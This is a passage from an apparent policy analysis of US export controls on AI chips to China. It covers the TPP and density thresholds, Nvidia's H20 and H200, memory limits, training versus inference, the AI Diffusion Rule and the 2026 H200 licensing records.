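| H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | Too slow to be restricted | Passed |

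The H20 falls outside every row of the control table. It is not in the higher level because its TPP is far below 4,800 and its density of 2.9 is below 5.92. It misses the first row of the lower level because its TPP is 32 points, or just over 1%, short of 2,400. It misses the second row because its density is below 3.2.

Nvidia reached these figures by using fewer of the processing cores on a large die. Chipmakers disable some cores anyway. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the full H100 design has 18,432 cores of one common type, but Nvidia's products use at most 16,896 of them, partly so that it can switch off defective ones. Disabling cores lowers the TPP without shrinking the die, so the density falls too. If Nvidia had built an equally fast chip on a die half as large as the H20's, the density would have been about 5.8 and Nvidia would have had to notify BIS before each new order. The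 density test therefore gives chipmakers a reason to sell China large chips with much of the silicon unused.

### Why BIS added performance density

BIS wanted to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. If an H100 were divided into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, well under 4,800, and a buyer could link all four to get the same total speed. But each would also have a quarter of the H100's area, so its performance density would still be 19.4, and it would need a license under the 2023 rule.

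The density limits apply only to chips with a TPP of at least 1,600. If Nvidia divided the same chip into ten, each piece would have a TPP of about 1,580 and fall outside both levels of control, whatever its density. A buyer would then need ten times as many chips, with many more links between them, and communication between the chips would reduce their combined speed.

Buyers can also combine large, slow chips. Seven H20s have a higher total TPP than one H100. BIS confirmed that the limits for AI chips, and for computers containing them, apply to the performance of a single chip. A server with eight H20s therefore passed, although their combined TPP is almost 19,000. CSIS calls combining chips this way "radically inefficient" but effective. The 2023 test made computing power more expensive for Chinese companies, since they needed more chips, space and electricity to reach the same speed,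 but it did not limit how much computing power they could assemble.

### Memory and the H20 licenses

Neither test limited a chip's memory. In December 2024, BIS added a limit for stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). According to the law firm Covington (2024), BIS explained that these stacks are important for producing advanced chips and provide the capacity and speed that AI models need. The rule took effect on December 2, but BIS allowed more time to comply with the memory controls (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024).

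ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls* gives the limit for high-bandwidth memory as 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. A stack with an area of 100 square millimeters would therefore be controlled above 200 gigabytes per second. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.25 License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* allows some exporters to sell memory below 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimeter, or 330 gigabytes per second for the same stack, if the sales meet its conditions. The seller must have its headquarters in the United States or a listed partner country, and must not have an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country.

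Del Sozzo and colleagues conclude that exporters can generally still sell the older HBM2 memory but generally need a license for HBM2E and later versions. The license requirement mattered to Huawei because, according to CSIS, its main AI chips still relied on Samsung's HBM2E. Chinese memory makers had not yet mastered HBM2E.

The December rule's memory limit did not affect Nvidia's H20, because it does not apply to memory already packaged with a processor. The limit made it harder for Chinese companies to produce their own AI chips, since they could no longer freely import advanced memory, but they could still buy an H20 with advanced memory attached.

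On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it also needed a license for the H20 and any other chip that matched the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof", according to a company filing to the US securities regulator (NVIDIA, 2025). The government was concerned that the chips could end up in a supercomputer. Fortune (2025) reported that the requirement also applied to AMD's MI308.

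The demand brought back link speed, which BIS had dropped 18 months earlier, and applied a memory limit to complete AI chips. Unlike the published tests, it used an existing product, the H20, as the standard. An engineer could compare a new chip's memory speed with the H20's, but would have struggled to work out what "combination" of memory and link speed would trigger the requirement.

Designing a chip for one market's rules is risky if the government can change them this way. NVIDIA (2025) reported a $4.5 billion charge for the quarter for excess H20 stock and purchase commitments. Fortune (2025) reported that the administration reversed course in July as part of a trade truce with China. The H20's legal position had changed twice in about four months without any change to the chip.

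### How fixed limits age

Del Sozzo and colleagues measured how quickly the gap between the best chips and a fixed limit grows, using data on 102 Nvidia data-center chips from the mid-2000s to 2025. They found that peak speed on 16-bit numbers doubled every 1.43 years, or about 62% growth a year. Memory size and memory speed doubled every 3.29 to 3.41 years.

Suppose the government limits both a chip's speed and its memory speed to those of today's best chip. If these trends continued, the best chip in five years would be about 11 times faster than the first limit and have about 2.8 times the memory speed allowed by the second. BIS might therefore have to revise the limit on chip speed long before the limit on memory speed.

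The study also compared the fastest Nvidia chip available in the United States, the B300, with the fastest that Nvidia could export under different policies:

- Under the October 2022 test, the B300's TPP was 3.54 times higher.
- Under the rules in force in 2025, which kept the October 2023 limits on speed and density, it was 23.6 times higher.
- After President Trump agreed to H200 sales in December 2025, the gap returned to 3.54 times.

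The first and last figures match because the H800 and H200 both have the H100's processing speed. The change from the 2022 test to the later limits widened the gap almost sevenfold, equivalent to nearly four years of chip improvement at the rate in the study. The decision to allow the H200 reversed that increase. Over this period, the choice of limit affected the gap at least as much as the steady improvement of chips did.

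These figures assume that the controls work and that no company outside their reach sells a comparable chip. They also compare single chips, so they do not show the difference in total computing power between the two countries. The B300 offered only 5.16 times as much TPP per dollar as the H20, which suggests that a Chinese company able to buy enough H20s could make up part of the difference. The dollar comparison is less certain, because Nvidia does not usually publish prices for these chips and the B300's price is an estimate.

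Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that any gap the controls create will last long. They point to Britain's restrictions on exporting textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution, which failed to keep the technology from American and European rivals. This is a reasonable warning about the long run, but it is little help in estimating how large a delay the chip controls could cause over a few years.

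### Peak speed and useful speed

TPP describes the most a chip could do under ideal conditions. Nvidia calculates its published speeds at the "boost clock", a rate the chip can maintain only for a limited time before heat forces it to slow down. Programs also spend time waiting for data from memory or other chips, though better software can reduce the waiting. Two chips with the same TPP can therefore differ considerably in how quickly they train a model or answer questions.

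The problem has grown because processors have improved faster than memory, a mismatch that CSIS calls the "memory wall". TPP counts only arithmetic, so it understates how useful the H20 is for some kinds of AI work. The H20 has about 15% of the H100's TPP, but Nvidia kept its memory fast and no longer had to slow its links to other chips.

BIS could instead test chips on actual AI programs. It would then have to choose the programs, keep updating them, and decide how to treat a chip that was under the limit when sold but exceeded it a year later because software had improved. Peak speed is a poorer measure of a chip's usefulness, but it is much easier to apply.

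### Fixed or moving limits

A fixed limit lets a company check whether a chip design complies before building it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), a report on how countries might monitor AI chips, argues that such limits are always imperfect but still workable. It cites as evidence the October 2023 rule, which Aarne and Petrie believe covered the relevant chips, so that widespread smuggling replaced legal workarounds.

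That is a fair description of the H100 and H800, but the H20 was also a legal way around the rule. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth in one quarter of early 2025, and the government decided that the H20 needed a license too in the same month that Aarne and Petrie published their report. The 2023 test worked well for keeping the fastest processors out of China, but much less well for keeping out every chip that would be valuable for AI.

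A fixed limit also suits someone who wants the largest possible lead, because the gap grows without any new rule. But it gradually covers more ordinary products. BIS exempted slower chips outside data centers because it did not want its expanded controls to cover more of them over time. The exemption ends at a TPP of 4,800, though, so more gaming cards will exceed that limit as they improve.

BIS has raised a performance limit before. The same control list has a separate entry for computers, which uses an older measure of combined processor speed. BIS raised that entry's limit from 29 to 70 units around the time of the 2023 chip rule. When companies asked about the AI chip limits, BIS promised to review them regularly but did not commit to raising or lowering them.

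Aarne and Petrie favor adjusting the limits as evidence comes in. A government might tighten them if developers learned to do dangerous things with chips below the threshold, and relax them if the danger proved smaller than expected. Better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips, but Aarne and Petrie argue that these improvements usually help developers with large amounts of computing power too, so the best-equipped should stay ahead. This argument supports using chip limits to preserve a lead, but not to keep China below a particular level of capability.

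A moving limit could rise with the speed of the best American chips, as it would under ITIF's proposal to sell new chips to China after a fixed wait. At the growth rate that Del Sozzo and colleagues found, a 12-month wait would leave Chinese buyers with chips about 62% as fast as the best American ones, on average, and a 6-month wait with chips about 78% as fast. These percentages would stay roughly constant, so the United States would give up the much larger lead in hardware that a fixed limit could produce.

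BIS could also tie the limit to the performance of chips that China can make, as the House Select Committee on the CCP proposed. By one reading, the H200 would already qualify for export, because Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it only marginally more powerful than Huawei's Ascend 910C. But the committee would count only chips that China can make in commercial quantities, and Del Sozzo and colleagues also cite an estimate that Huawei's production capacity in 2025 was 5.3% of Nvidia's. BIS would have to decide how many units of a chip Huawei must produce before that chip can set the limit, and Huawei and the Chinese government have a strong incentive to hide the number it produces.

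## Training, inference and what restricted chips can still do

A chip that passes the export limits can be slow at training AI models but fast at generating text, because the two tasks use the chip differently. The H20 has about 15% of the H100's peak speed, yet it can generate an answer for a single user faster than the H100 can.

### Why training needs fast processors and links

AI models handle text in fragments called tokens, each a short word or part of one. During training, the developer already has the text the model will learn from, so the chips can work on thousands of tokens at once. They read a block of weights from memory and use it on many tokens before they need the next block. This keeps the processor busy, so the processor's speed largely determines how long training takes.

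*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training V3, DeepSeek's main model of late 2024, took about 250 billion operations per token. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the total was about 3.7 trillion trillion operations. A single H100 running at its peak speed would need almost 120 years to perform them.

Developers therefore divide the work among thousands of chips, which have to combine their results at every step. V3's "mixture of experts" design adds to the traffic between chips. Most of its weights belong to separate groups called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for any one token, which saves much of the arithmetic. But the experts are on different chips, so the chips have to keep sending tokens to each other, and slow links leave the processors idle.

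### Why generating text depends on memory

Chips can process all of a user's question at once, much as they do in training. Generating the answer takes longer because the chips produce one token at a time and, for each token, read the model's weights and a stored record of the conversation so far. Zhao and colleagues explain that modern processors finish the arithmetic so quickly that reading from memory becomes the main bottleneck.

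When one chip runs a model with 70 billion weights for a single user, and each weight is stored in one byte, the chip reads 70 gigabytes for every token it generates. It also performs about 140 billion operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each weight.

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed on 16-bit numbers (trillion operations per second) | 989 | 148 |
| Memory speed (terabytes per second) | 3.35 | 4.0 |
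| Arithmetic for one token (milliseconds) | 0.14 | 0.95 |
| Reading the weights for one token (milliseconds) | 20.9 | 17.5 |
| Most tokens per second for one user | 48 | 57 |

A chip can calculate while it reads from memory, so the slower of the two tasks determines its speed. Here, reading is the slower task on both chips, and the H20 is 19% faster than the H100. The H20 would be slower on a long question, taking at least 3.8 seconds to process 4,000 tokens of input, compared with about 0.6 seconds for the H100.

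A chip serving several users at once can read the weights once for all of them but has to do the arithmetic for each, so arithmetic speed matters more as the number of users grows. With short conversations, the H100 overtakes the H20 at a little over 20 users, and at about 150 users it could produce almost seven times as much text.

Memory size can matter more in longer conversations. Zhao and colleagues report that Qwen-2.5 72B, a model of about this size from the Chinese company Alibaba, stores roughly 328 kilobytes for every token of conversation. At that rate, a 4,000-token conversation takes up 1.3 gigabytes. The usual H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and the H20 has 96, so once the weights are loaded, the H100 can hold 7 such conversations and the H20 can hold 19. The H20 would then produce more than twice as much text in total. Large services spread a model over many chips, which makes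 the H100's smaller memory less of a problem, so neither chip is better for all inference.

### DeepSeek's V3 run

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the run took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on the whole cluster. Pre-training, in which the model learns from a huge general collection of text, took 2.664 million of those hours. DeepSeek used another 119,000 to train the model to handle longer documents, and only 5,000 for post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and give useful answers.

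At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the total came to $5.576 million. This covers only the final run, not DeepSeek's earlier research or the experiments it used to choose the model's design and data. Because the calculation uses a rental price, it does not show what the company paid for its cluster. The cost table also does not list staff or the training of the R1 model that DeepSeek used to help teach V3 to reason during post-training.

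The chip-hours are more useful than the dollar cost for judging export controls, because they show how much hardware DeepSeek, a Chinese company, needed to train a model that it found comparable to leading American ones of the time, such as GPT-4o.

Nvidia had cut the speed of the H800's links to other chips in the same server from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. Zhao and colleagues describe how DeepSeek adapted by putting eight fast network cards in each server, avoiding a common method of splitting each layer of a model between chips, and sending each token to experts on no more than four servers. These changes took engineering effort, and they used some computing power because part of each processor had to manage the traffic.

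The controls also limited the size of the cluster. DeepSeek had designed a network that could in theory connect 16,384 chips, but "due to policy and regulatory constraints" it installed just over 2,000. DeepSeek could work around slow links but not a shortage of chips. The H20 would have made that shortage worse. Based on peak speed alone, DeepSeek would have needed about 13,700 H20s to finish training in the same time, though the real number might have been lower because slower processors lose less time waiting for data.

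### Tencent's H20s

In November 2024, Tencent released the model Hunyuan-Large and stated in its documentation that it had trained the model on H20s. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) cited this case in *Whack-a-Chip* to argue that controls based on chip performance were becoming futile. They listed the techniques Tencent used to get more out of a slower chip, including a mixture-of-experts design, numbers stored in fewer bits, and software that splits a model across the memory of many chips. They also considered the H20's large memory an advantage over the older chips many American researchers were using. They suggested that, instead of relying on broad controls, the government identify dangerous uses of AI and test how well developers could achieve them on limited hardware.

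They also checked Tencent's code for signs of the hardware. The code used a communication library that works only with Nvidia chips, a number format Nvidia introduced with the A100 generation, and a feature Nvidia reserves for data-center chips. These clues ruled out many alternatives but could not distinguish an H20 from an A100 or H100, so the identification depends on Tencent's own statement.

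The argument that the controls are futile has other weaknesses. Gupta and colleagues wrote that the H20 offers three-quarters of the H100's performance, but its peak speed is less than a sixth of the H100's. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the H20 is six times less powerful than the H200, which uses the same processor as the H100. If Tencent needed six or seven H20s to replace each H100, the controls raised its costs considerably. *Whack-a-Chip* does not say how many chips Tencent used or for how long, so it does not show how much those costs rose. American developers can also use the same techniques on better chips, which is Aarne and Petrie's general reply to the argument that efficiency gains undermine the controls.

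The case shows that a company with enough H20s could train a competitive model. The US government did nearly the opposite of what Gupta and colleagues had recommended, and required a license for the H20 five months later.

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) found in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that Chinese research's relative emphasis on efficiency, including model compression and cheaper inference, grew after 2022. The timing fits a response to the controls, but companies also want cheaper inference for commercial reasons.

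### Training on Huawei's chips

By mid-2026, Chinese companies widely used domestic chips for inference, but training on them was harder. On June 17, Shen (2026) wrote in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* that none of China's top models was known to have been pre-trained on Chinese chips. Feng (2026) also wrote in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* that Chinese chipmakers were struggling with training.

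Companies and officials nevertheless reported several large training runs in 2026. In early June, the Shenzhen government said that a cluster of 1,000 Huawei Ascend 910C chips had post-trained a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion weights (James 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). The delivery company Meituan built LongCat-2.0, also with 1.6 trillion weights, without Nvidia hardware (Udinmwen 2026, *LongCat-2.0 outperformed Gemini 3.1 Pro on several coding benchmarks*). China's state-run Global Times reported that Meituan used 50,000 Chinese chips, and that TikTok's owner, ByteDance, has also pre-trained its Seed-OSS model on Chinese chips (cited in 정 2026, *美 반도체 규제 맞선 中⋯자국산 칩으로 AI 개발 가속*). DeepSeek may train its V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips, according to a Chinese newspaper's November report cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans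 to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

Engineers' accounts give a better idea of the difficulties. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, describes post-training DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-weight model on 910Cs. With publicly available software settings, the team used less than 12% of the chips' peak speed. Communication took about half the chips' working time, and in one important part of the model the arithmetic units sat mostly idle while the chips moved data. After the engineers reorganized the work and rewrote key software, they reached 34%. Another company using the original settings would have needed almost three times as many chips for the same work.

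A figure of 34% is not low in itself. *Mecellem Models* (2026), on Turkish legal models, reports only about 20% on H100s, although those models were roughly a thousand times smaller. Huawei's disadvantage here was how much work it took to reach a normal level. Nvidia's customers can often avoid that work because many others have already tuned software for Nvidia chips.

China Telecom's AI laboratory designed its model around the Ascend 910C. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) describes pre-training a model with 285 billion weights on 8,192 of these chips. The engineers considered the 910C strong at the large multiplications that make up most of a model's arithmetic, but relatively slow at moving data to and from memory. They therefore chose 45 wide layers over 60 narrower ones, which made training about 10% faster. They also found that keeping background programs off the ordinary processors that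 direct the AI chips raised speed by 1–2% on 512 chips and by 5–10% on 8,192. Small delays matter more in a large cluster because thousands of chips may have to wait for one.

Inference on Huawei's chips has software problems too. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) finds that the Ascend version of vLLM, a popular open-source program for running models, has only some of the features of the Nvidia version.

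Companies have little reason to publicize failed training runs, so the public record probably makes training on Chinese chips look easier than it is. Even so, it shows that Huawei's chips can train very large models. How far the controls can hold China back now depends more on how many chips Huawei can make and how efficiently developers use them. Computing power is still scarce. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that on December 6, the founder of the Chinese AI company MiniMax gave its new M4 model 50 points out of 100 and named limited computing power as the biggest constraint in building it.

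### How reinforcement learning blurs the line

Developers now train models partly by having them generate text. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful ones more likely. If a model makes 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems and writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning per attempt, the chips have to generate 320 million tokens for one round of learning, one token at a time within each attempt.

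This part of training is inference, so it benefits from the H20's fast memory. Zhao and colleagues call generation speed a critical bottleneck in reinforcement learning. China Telecom's engineers use one group of chips to generate attempts while another group adjusts the weights. A company could use chips with modest processors to generate attempts and save its fastest processors for adjusting the weights.

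Long reasoning also blurs the line between training and inference. A model can often answer a hard question better if it writes out more reasoning first, so extra inference can improve results without changing the weights. Developers can also collect good answers and train another model on them, as DeepSeek did when it used R1's reasoning to help train V3. A company that bought an H20 to run a chatbot could use it to generate training data at night.

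### Whether to restrict inference

The case for restricting only training is that training creates new capabilities, whereas inference uses existing ones. Most inference is ordinary commercial work, such as answering customers' questions. Since Chinese companies already run models on domestic chips, blocking sales of American inference chips may mainly move sales from Nvidia to Huawei. The November 2026 remote access rule partly follows this approach, since BIS aimed it at the training of advanced models and left room for commercial recommender systems.

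Supporters of restricting inference as well can reply that a finished model is useful only when someone runs it. If two countries had equally good models, the one with ten times the inference capacity could run ten times as many AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks largely on their own. Those agents could look for weaknesses in software, run AI experiments or analyze intelligence. In the earlier example, one H20 could serve ten agents at about 48 tokens per second each, so 100,000 H20s could run a million agents. The number would be much lower with a larger model or longer records of past work, but it would still grow with the number of chips.

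That argument works for uses that need scale, but many military uses do not. Eight H20s in one server have 768 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold all of V3 at one byte per weight, while eight standard H100s have 640, which is too little. Zhao and colleagues note that V3 can even run at nearly 20 tokens per second on a server that costs about $10,000 and has a consumer graphics card. Chip controls can therefore limit how many copies of a good model an army runs, and how fast, but they cannot stop it from running one it already has.

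### What each position implies for limits and measurement

A government that wanted to restrict only training would limit processor speed and the links between chips, and could leave memory unrestricted. The October 2023 test came close to this, although it did not limit links. A government could also cap the size of a training run, but developers might split the work to stay under the cap. Members of Tang and Tran's working group suggested that if a developer could divide a job among about ten clusters, the cap might have to be ten times lower. Reinforcement learning makes splitting the work easier, because separate clusters can generate attempts without constantly exchanging data.

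Restricting inference requires a limit on memory, which the government imposed on the H20 in April 2025. But a per-chip limit is not enough on its own. The total number of chips matters more, because a company can serve more users or run more agents by adding servers, which barely need to communicate with each other.

The two positions also lead to different ways of counting. To judge a policy aimed at training, analysts need to know how much processing speed Chinese companies have in large, well-connected clusters and how large their biggest training runs are. To judge one aimed at inference, they would add up memory speed and size across all of a country's AI chips, including those in small data centers. The results can differ widely. A stock of 100,000 H20s equals about 15,000 H100s by peak processing speed but about 119,000 by memory speed.

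## Limits on how many chips may go where

Limits on individual chips don't cap a country's total computing power, so since 2025 the US government has also tried to control how many chips countries can buy. The AI Diffusion Rule would have given most countries an allowance of chips. The January 2026 rule on the H200 instead tied sales to China to how many H200s American customers had bought.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

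BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. It divided the world into three groups:

- The United States and 18 close partners, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan, faced almost no limits.
- Most other countries, including Poland and India, each got an allowance of 790 million TPP for the years 2025 to 2027.
- China, the other countries in Group D:5 and Macau remained under a presumption of denial.

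In TPP, the rules' measure of chip speed, the middle group's allowance equaled about 50,000 H100s, or about 14,000 of the much faster B300s.

BIS wanted to stop Chinese buyers from getting chips through other countries and to keep the most advanced AI development in the United States and its closest partners. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, writes in rebuilding.tech's proposal *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* that BIS kept adding countries to its controls partly because evidence of smuggling was growing.

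A data center company could get more chips by applying for trusted status, which BIS calls "validated end user". A company from the United States or a close partner could then build in middle-group countries without using up their national allowances, as long as it put no more than 7% of its AI computing power in any one of them. A company from the middle group could get a separate, larger allowance, but it had to be able to show that its chips had not left the country.

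Small orders needed no license and did not count toward the national allowance. Each company could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year this way, or about 1,700 H100s, which Burga valued at $42.5 million. He expected smugglers to exploit this exemption, because anyone can set up a shell company online for a few thousand dollars. Thirty shell companies could have bought more in one year than a country's three-year allowance.

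Even one such order could have been useful to an AI developer. With 1,700 H100s, DeepSeek could have completed its training run for V3 in about 68 days, compared with the 57 days it actually took. Burga proposed lowering the limit to about 200 H100s in countries with a higher risk of diversion, and keeping the full amount only for chips with approved security features. A smuggler using ordinary chips would then have needed almost 250 shell companies to match the national allowance.

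### Why BIS dropped it

Industry and allied governments protested, according to Morrison Foerster. Some countries in the middle group, such as Poland, Iceland, Turkey and Colombia, had faced no restrictions on AI chips before. Burga, who wanted tighter limits on small orders, warned that broad restrictions would encourage foreign customers to look for suppliers outside the United States.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. In November 2026, it formally rescinded most of the rule and went back to requiring licenses for particular countries, adding Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries. Since BIS never enforced the national allowances, there is no evidence of whether they would have reduced diversion.

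The long gap between these decisions also caused confusion about older restrictions that the rule had restated. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, says the Commerce Department acknowledged in May 2026 that suspending the rule had let Chinese firms buy high-end AI components without a license for over a year (FDD 2026). But BIS said in its guidance that month that such sales had needed licenses throughout. Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's claims about past data center projects are open to challenge. If companies relied on the suspension, those sales may not appear in any license record.

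### The H20 revenue deal

The Trump administration moved toward allowing sales to China under certain conditions. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from selling the H20 and MI308 in China, in return for export licenses.

The deal gave the US government a share of the revenue from sales but set no public limit on the number of chips sold. If Nvidia had kept selling H20s at the early 2025 rate of $4.6 billion a quarter, the government would have received about $690 million each quarter. But China told its technology companies to stop ordering the chip, so there was little revenue to share.

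The payments were also legally doubtful. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids charging a fee for a license application. The government collected its share of H200 sales as an import tariff instead. President Trump's December 2025 announcement had allowed those sales in exchange for a 25% fee, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra.

### The January 2026 rule on the H200

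The Bureau of Industry and Security limits case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The memory limit covers all of the chip's memory, whether or not the manufacturer packaged it with the processor.

| Chip | TPP | Memory speed (gigabytes per second) | Within both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | About 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
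| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B300 | About 56,000 | 8,000 | No |

The limits leave very little room above the MI325X, which suggests that BIS chose the products first and the numbers afterwards.

An exporter must also meet these conditions:

- **Quantity:** Total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the amount shipped to customers in the United States for use there.
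- **American supply:** The sale must not delay American customers' orders or take factory capacity away from chips for them.
- **Testing:** An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must confirm each shipment's specifications there. It can test a sample of each batch.
- **Buyers:** The chips must not be for military, intelligence or weapons uses, and nobody on the Entity List may take part in the sale.
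- **Remote users:** The exporter must name the intended users in China and seven other places who will rent the chips over a network, as well as those whose parent companies are based there.
- **Trained models:** A buyer that rents out the chips may not pass on the weights of models trained on them to anyone the application did not name, unless BIS agrees.

The easier review applies only to exports from the United States. A shipment straight from the factory in Taiwan to China still faces a presumption of denial, which gives Nvidia a strong reason to ship through the United States, where the government can charge its tariff.

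Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said in a BIS press release that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem". At a congressional hearing in January, Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, said such sales would "supercharge" China's military modernization (The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026)).

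The customer checks would limit the military risk only if BIS could enforce them. BIS said it would routinely confirm relevant parts of exporters' certifications, but Tang and Tran think the conditions will be hard to audit once the chips are in China.

### How the 50% cap works

The explanation at the start of the rule counts units shipped, while the regulation itself counts TPP. For a single product, the two methods give the same answer because every unit has the same TPP.

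The calculation starts when the product first went on sale to American customers and runs until the date of the application. If Nvidia had shipped 2 million H200s in the United States by then, it could send up to 1 million to China. The cap has some odd effects:

- If a company makes a chip only for China, its American shipments are zero, and so is its allowance. Taken literally, the rule therefore gives no easier review to the H20, although that chip is much slower than the H200.
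- The cap does not fall when American companies retire their chips. Tang and Tran note that US data centers are already taking H200s out of service, so China could eventually have more than half as many working H200s as the United States.
- Each product has its own cap. AMD's sales of the MI325X do not reduce the number of H200s that Nvidia can sell.

Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the policy would let Chinese companies buy just under 1 million H200s. This was more than twice the number of comparable chips they expected Chinese factories to make in 2026. One million H200s have a combined TPP of about 15.8 billion, 20 times the allowance that the Diffusion Rule, issued a year earlier, would have given Poland. Polish companies could have obtained chips beyond that allowance through trusted data centers and small orders.

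### What BIS approved and what arrived

Public license records for the H200 are unusually detailed because a congressional committee voted to release them. BIS normally keeps such information confidential, but the Export Control Reform Act allows its release if withholding it would be against the national interest. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls this release the most detailed disclosure in the history of the act.

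The numbers fell sharply between the applications and the deliveries:

| Stage | Chips | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD asked to sell | 3.4 million | License records, December 2025 to May 2026 |
| BIS approved | 879,868 | Same records |
| Waiting in Hong Kong | About 600,000 H200s | Two unnamed people, November 2026 |
| Beijing might admit | Fewer than 200,000 H200s | Press report, July 2026 |
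| Several large internet companies received | About 10,000 H200s each | One unnamed person, November 2026 |

BIS approved about a quarter of what the companies requested. According to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), the approvals included 75,000 chips for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. These three companies and Tencent, all on the Defense Department's list of alleged Chinese military companies, accounted for about 31% of the approved total.

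Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) quotes Chris McGuire, a former US official, who said this cast doubt on whether the Commerce Department had done a serious security review. It also cites a Bloomberg Law report that some of the buyers joined the list only after BIS had approved their licenses. The H200 rule bars "military end users", a separate category in the export regulations, but does not exclude a company merely for being on that list, so BIS could approve a sale to Tencent without breaking its own conditions.

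Other details in the records are harder to defend. The committee said every application rated the risk of diversion as "low", so the rating did not help distinguish risky buyers from safe ones. Nvidia's applications also named Maginfra and New Matrix, two companies that the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, called suspected smuggling fronts. The New York Times reported that both had empty offices and ties to companies under national security sanctions. Mast's comments did not make clear whether BIS had approved sales involving them.

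According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, three people with knowledge of the matter said Kessler pressed staff to speed up approvals. Nvidia said the review took more than half a year and that the approvals came with strict conditions.

As of May 11, the records described the shipments as "approved, not shipped". Kessler told Congress in July that deliveries had begun (The Standard, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*). They were still negligible that month, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026).

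Beijing held up most of the rest. In August, James reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) that Beijing was approving imports case by case and that each company had to keep most of its American allowance outside the mainland. By November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so a chip can count as having reached China under those rules while it is still waiting to enter the mainland.

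Nvidia's accounts are hard to reconcile with a stockpile of that size. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending October 25, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If those sales covered all 600,000 chips, Nvidia would have received only $4,000 for each. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, the sales would cover only 80,000 chips. Nvidia may have recorded some of the sales in other quarters, or the stockpile may be smaller than the two unnamed people believed.

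The deliveries reported in the press add up to tens of thousands of chips on the mainland. The true number could be higher, since Reuters also heard of small shipments through intermediaries, but it is still far below the number BIS approved. Beijing's import policy therefore limited H200 supplies much more than the American cap did. In November, Nvidia said it had no plans for further shipments and did not explain why.

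A US license to sell the H200 could not keep China dependent on American chips, because the Chinese government was willing to leave demand for the chip unmet. Chinese companies clearly wanted it. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland, about three times the price a year earlier. But in July, The Information reported that officials wanted companies to use their limited H200s for training and to give priority to Chinese chips for inference.

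### Subsidiaries of listed companies

A quantity limit for one buyer is of little use if the buyer can order through another company. BIS tried to close this gap for companies on the Entity List in September 2025. Until then, a license requirement for a listed company did not automatically cover its legally separate subsidiaries. The new rule extended the requirement to any company in which listed companies together owned at least 50%. If one listed company owned 30% of a chip buyer and another owned 25%, sales to that buyer would need a license too.

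In November 2025, BIS suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade truce with China. Unless the government extended the suspension, the rule came back into force on November 10, 2026.

The rule on subsidiaries makes less difference for advanced AI chips than for ordinary goods, because every buyer in China already needs a license for an H200, no matter who owns the buyer. The rule would matter mainly when license applications are reviewed, since a subsidiary covered by the Entity List could not meet the conditions for easier treatment. It would not cover a business that a company on the list has sold and no longer owns, as with Huawei's Honor phone business.

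### Bills in Congress

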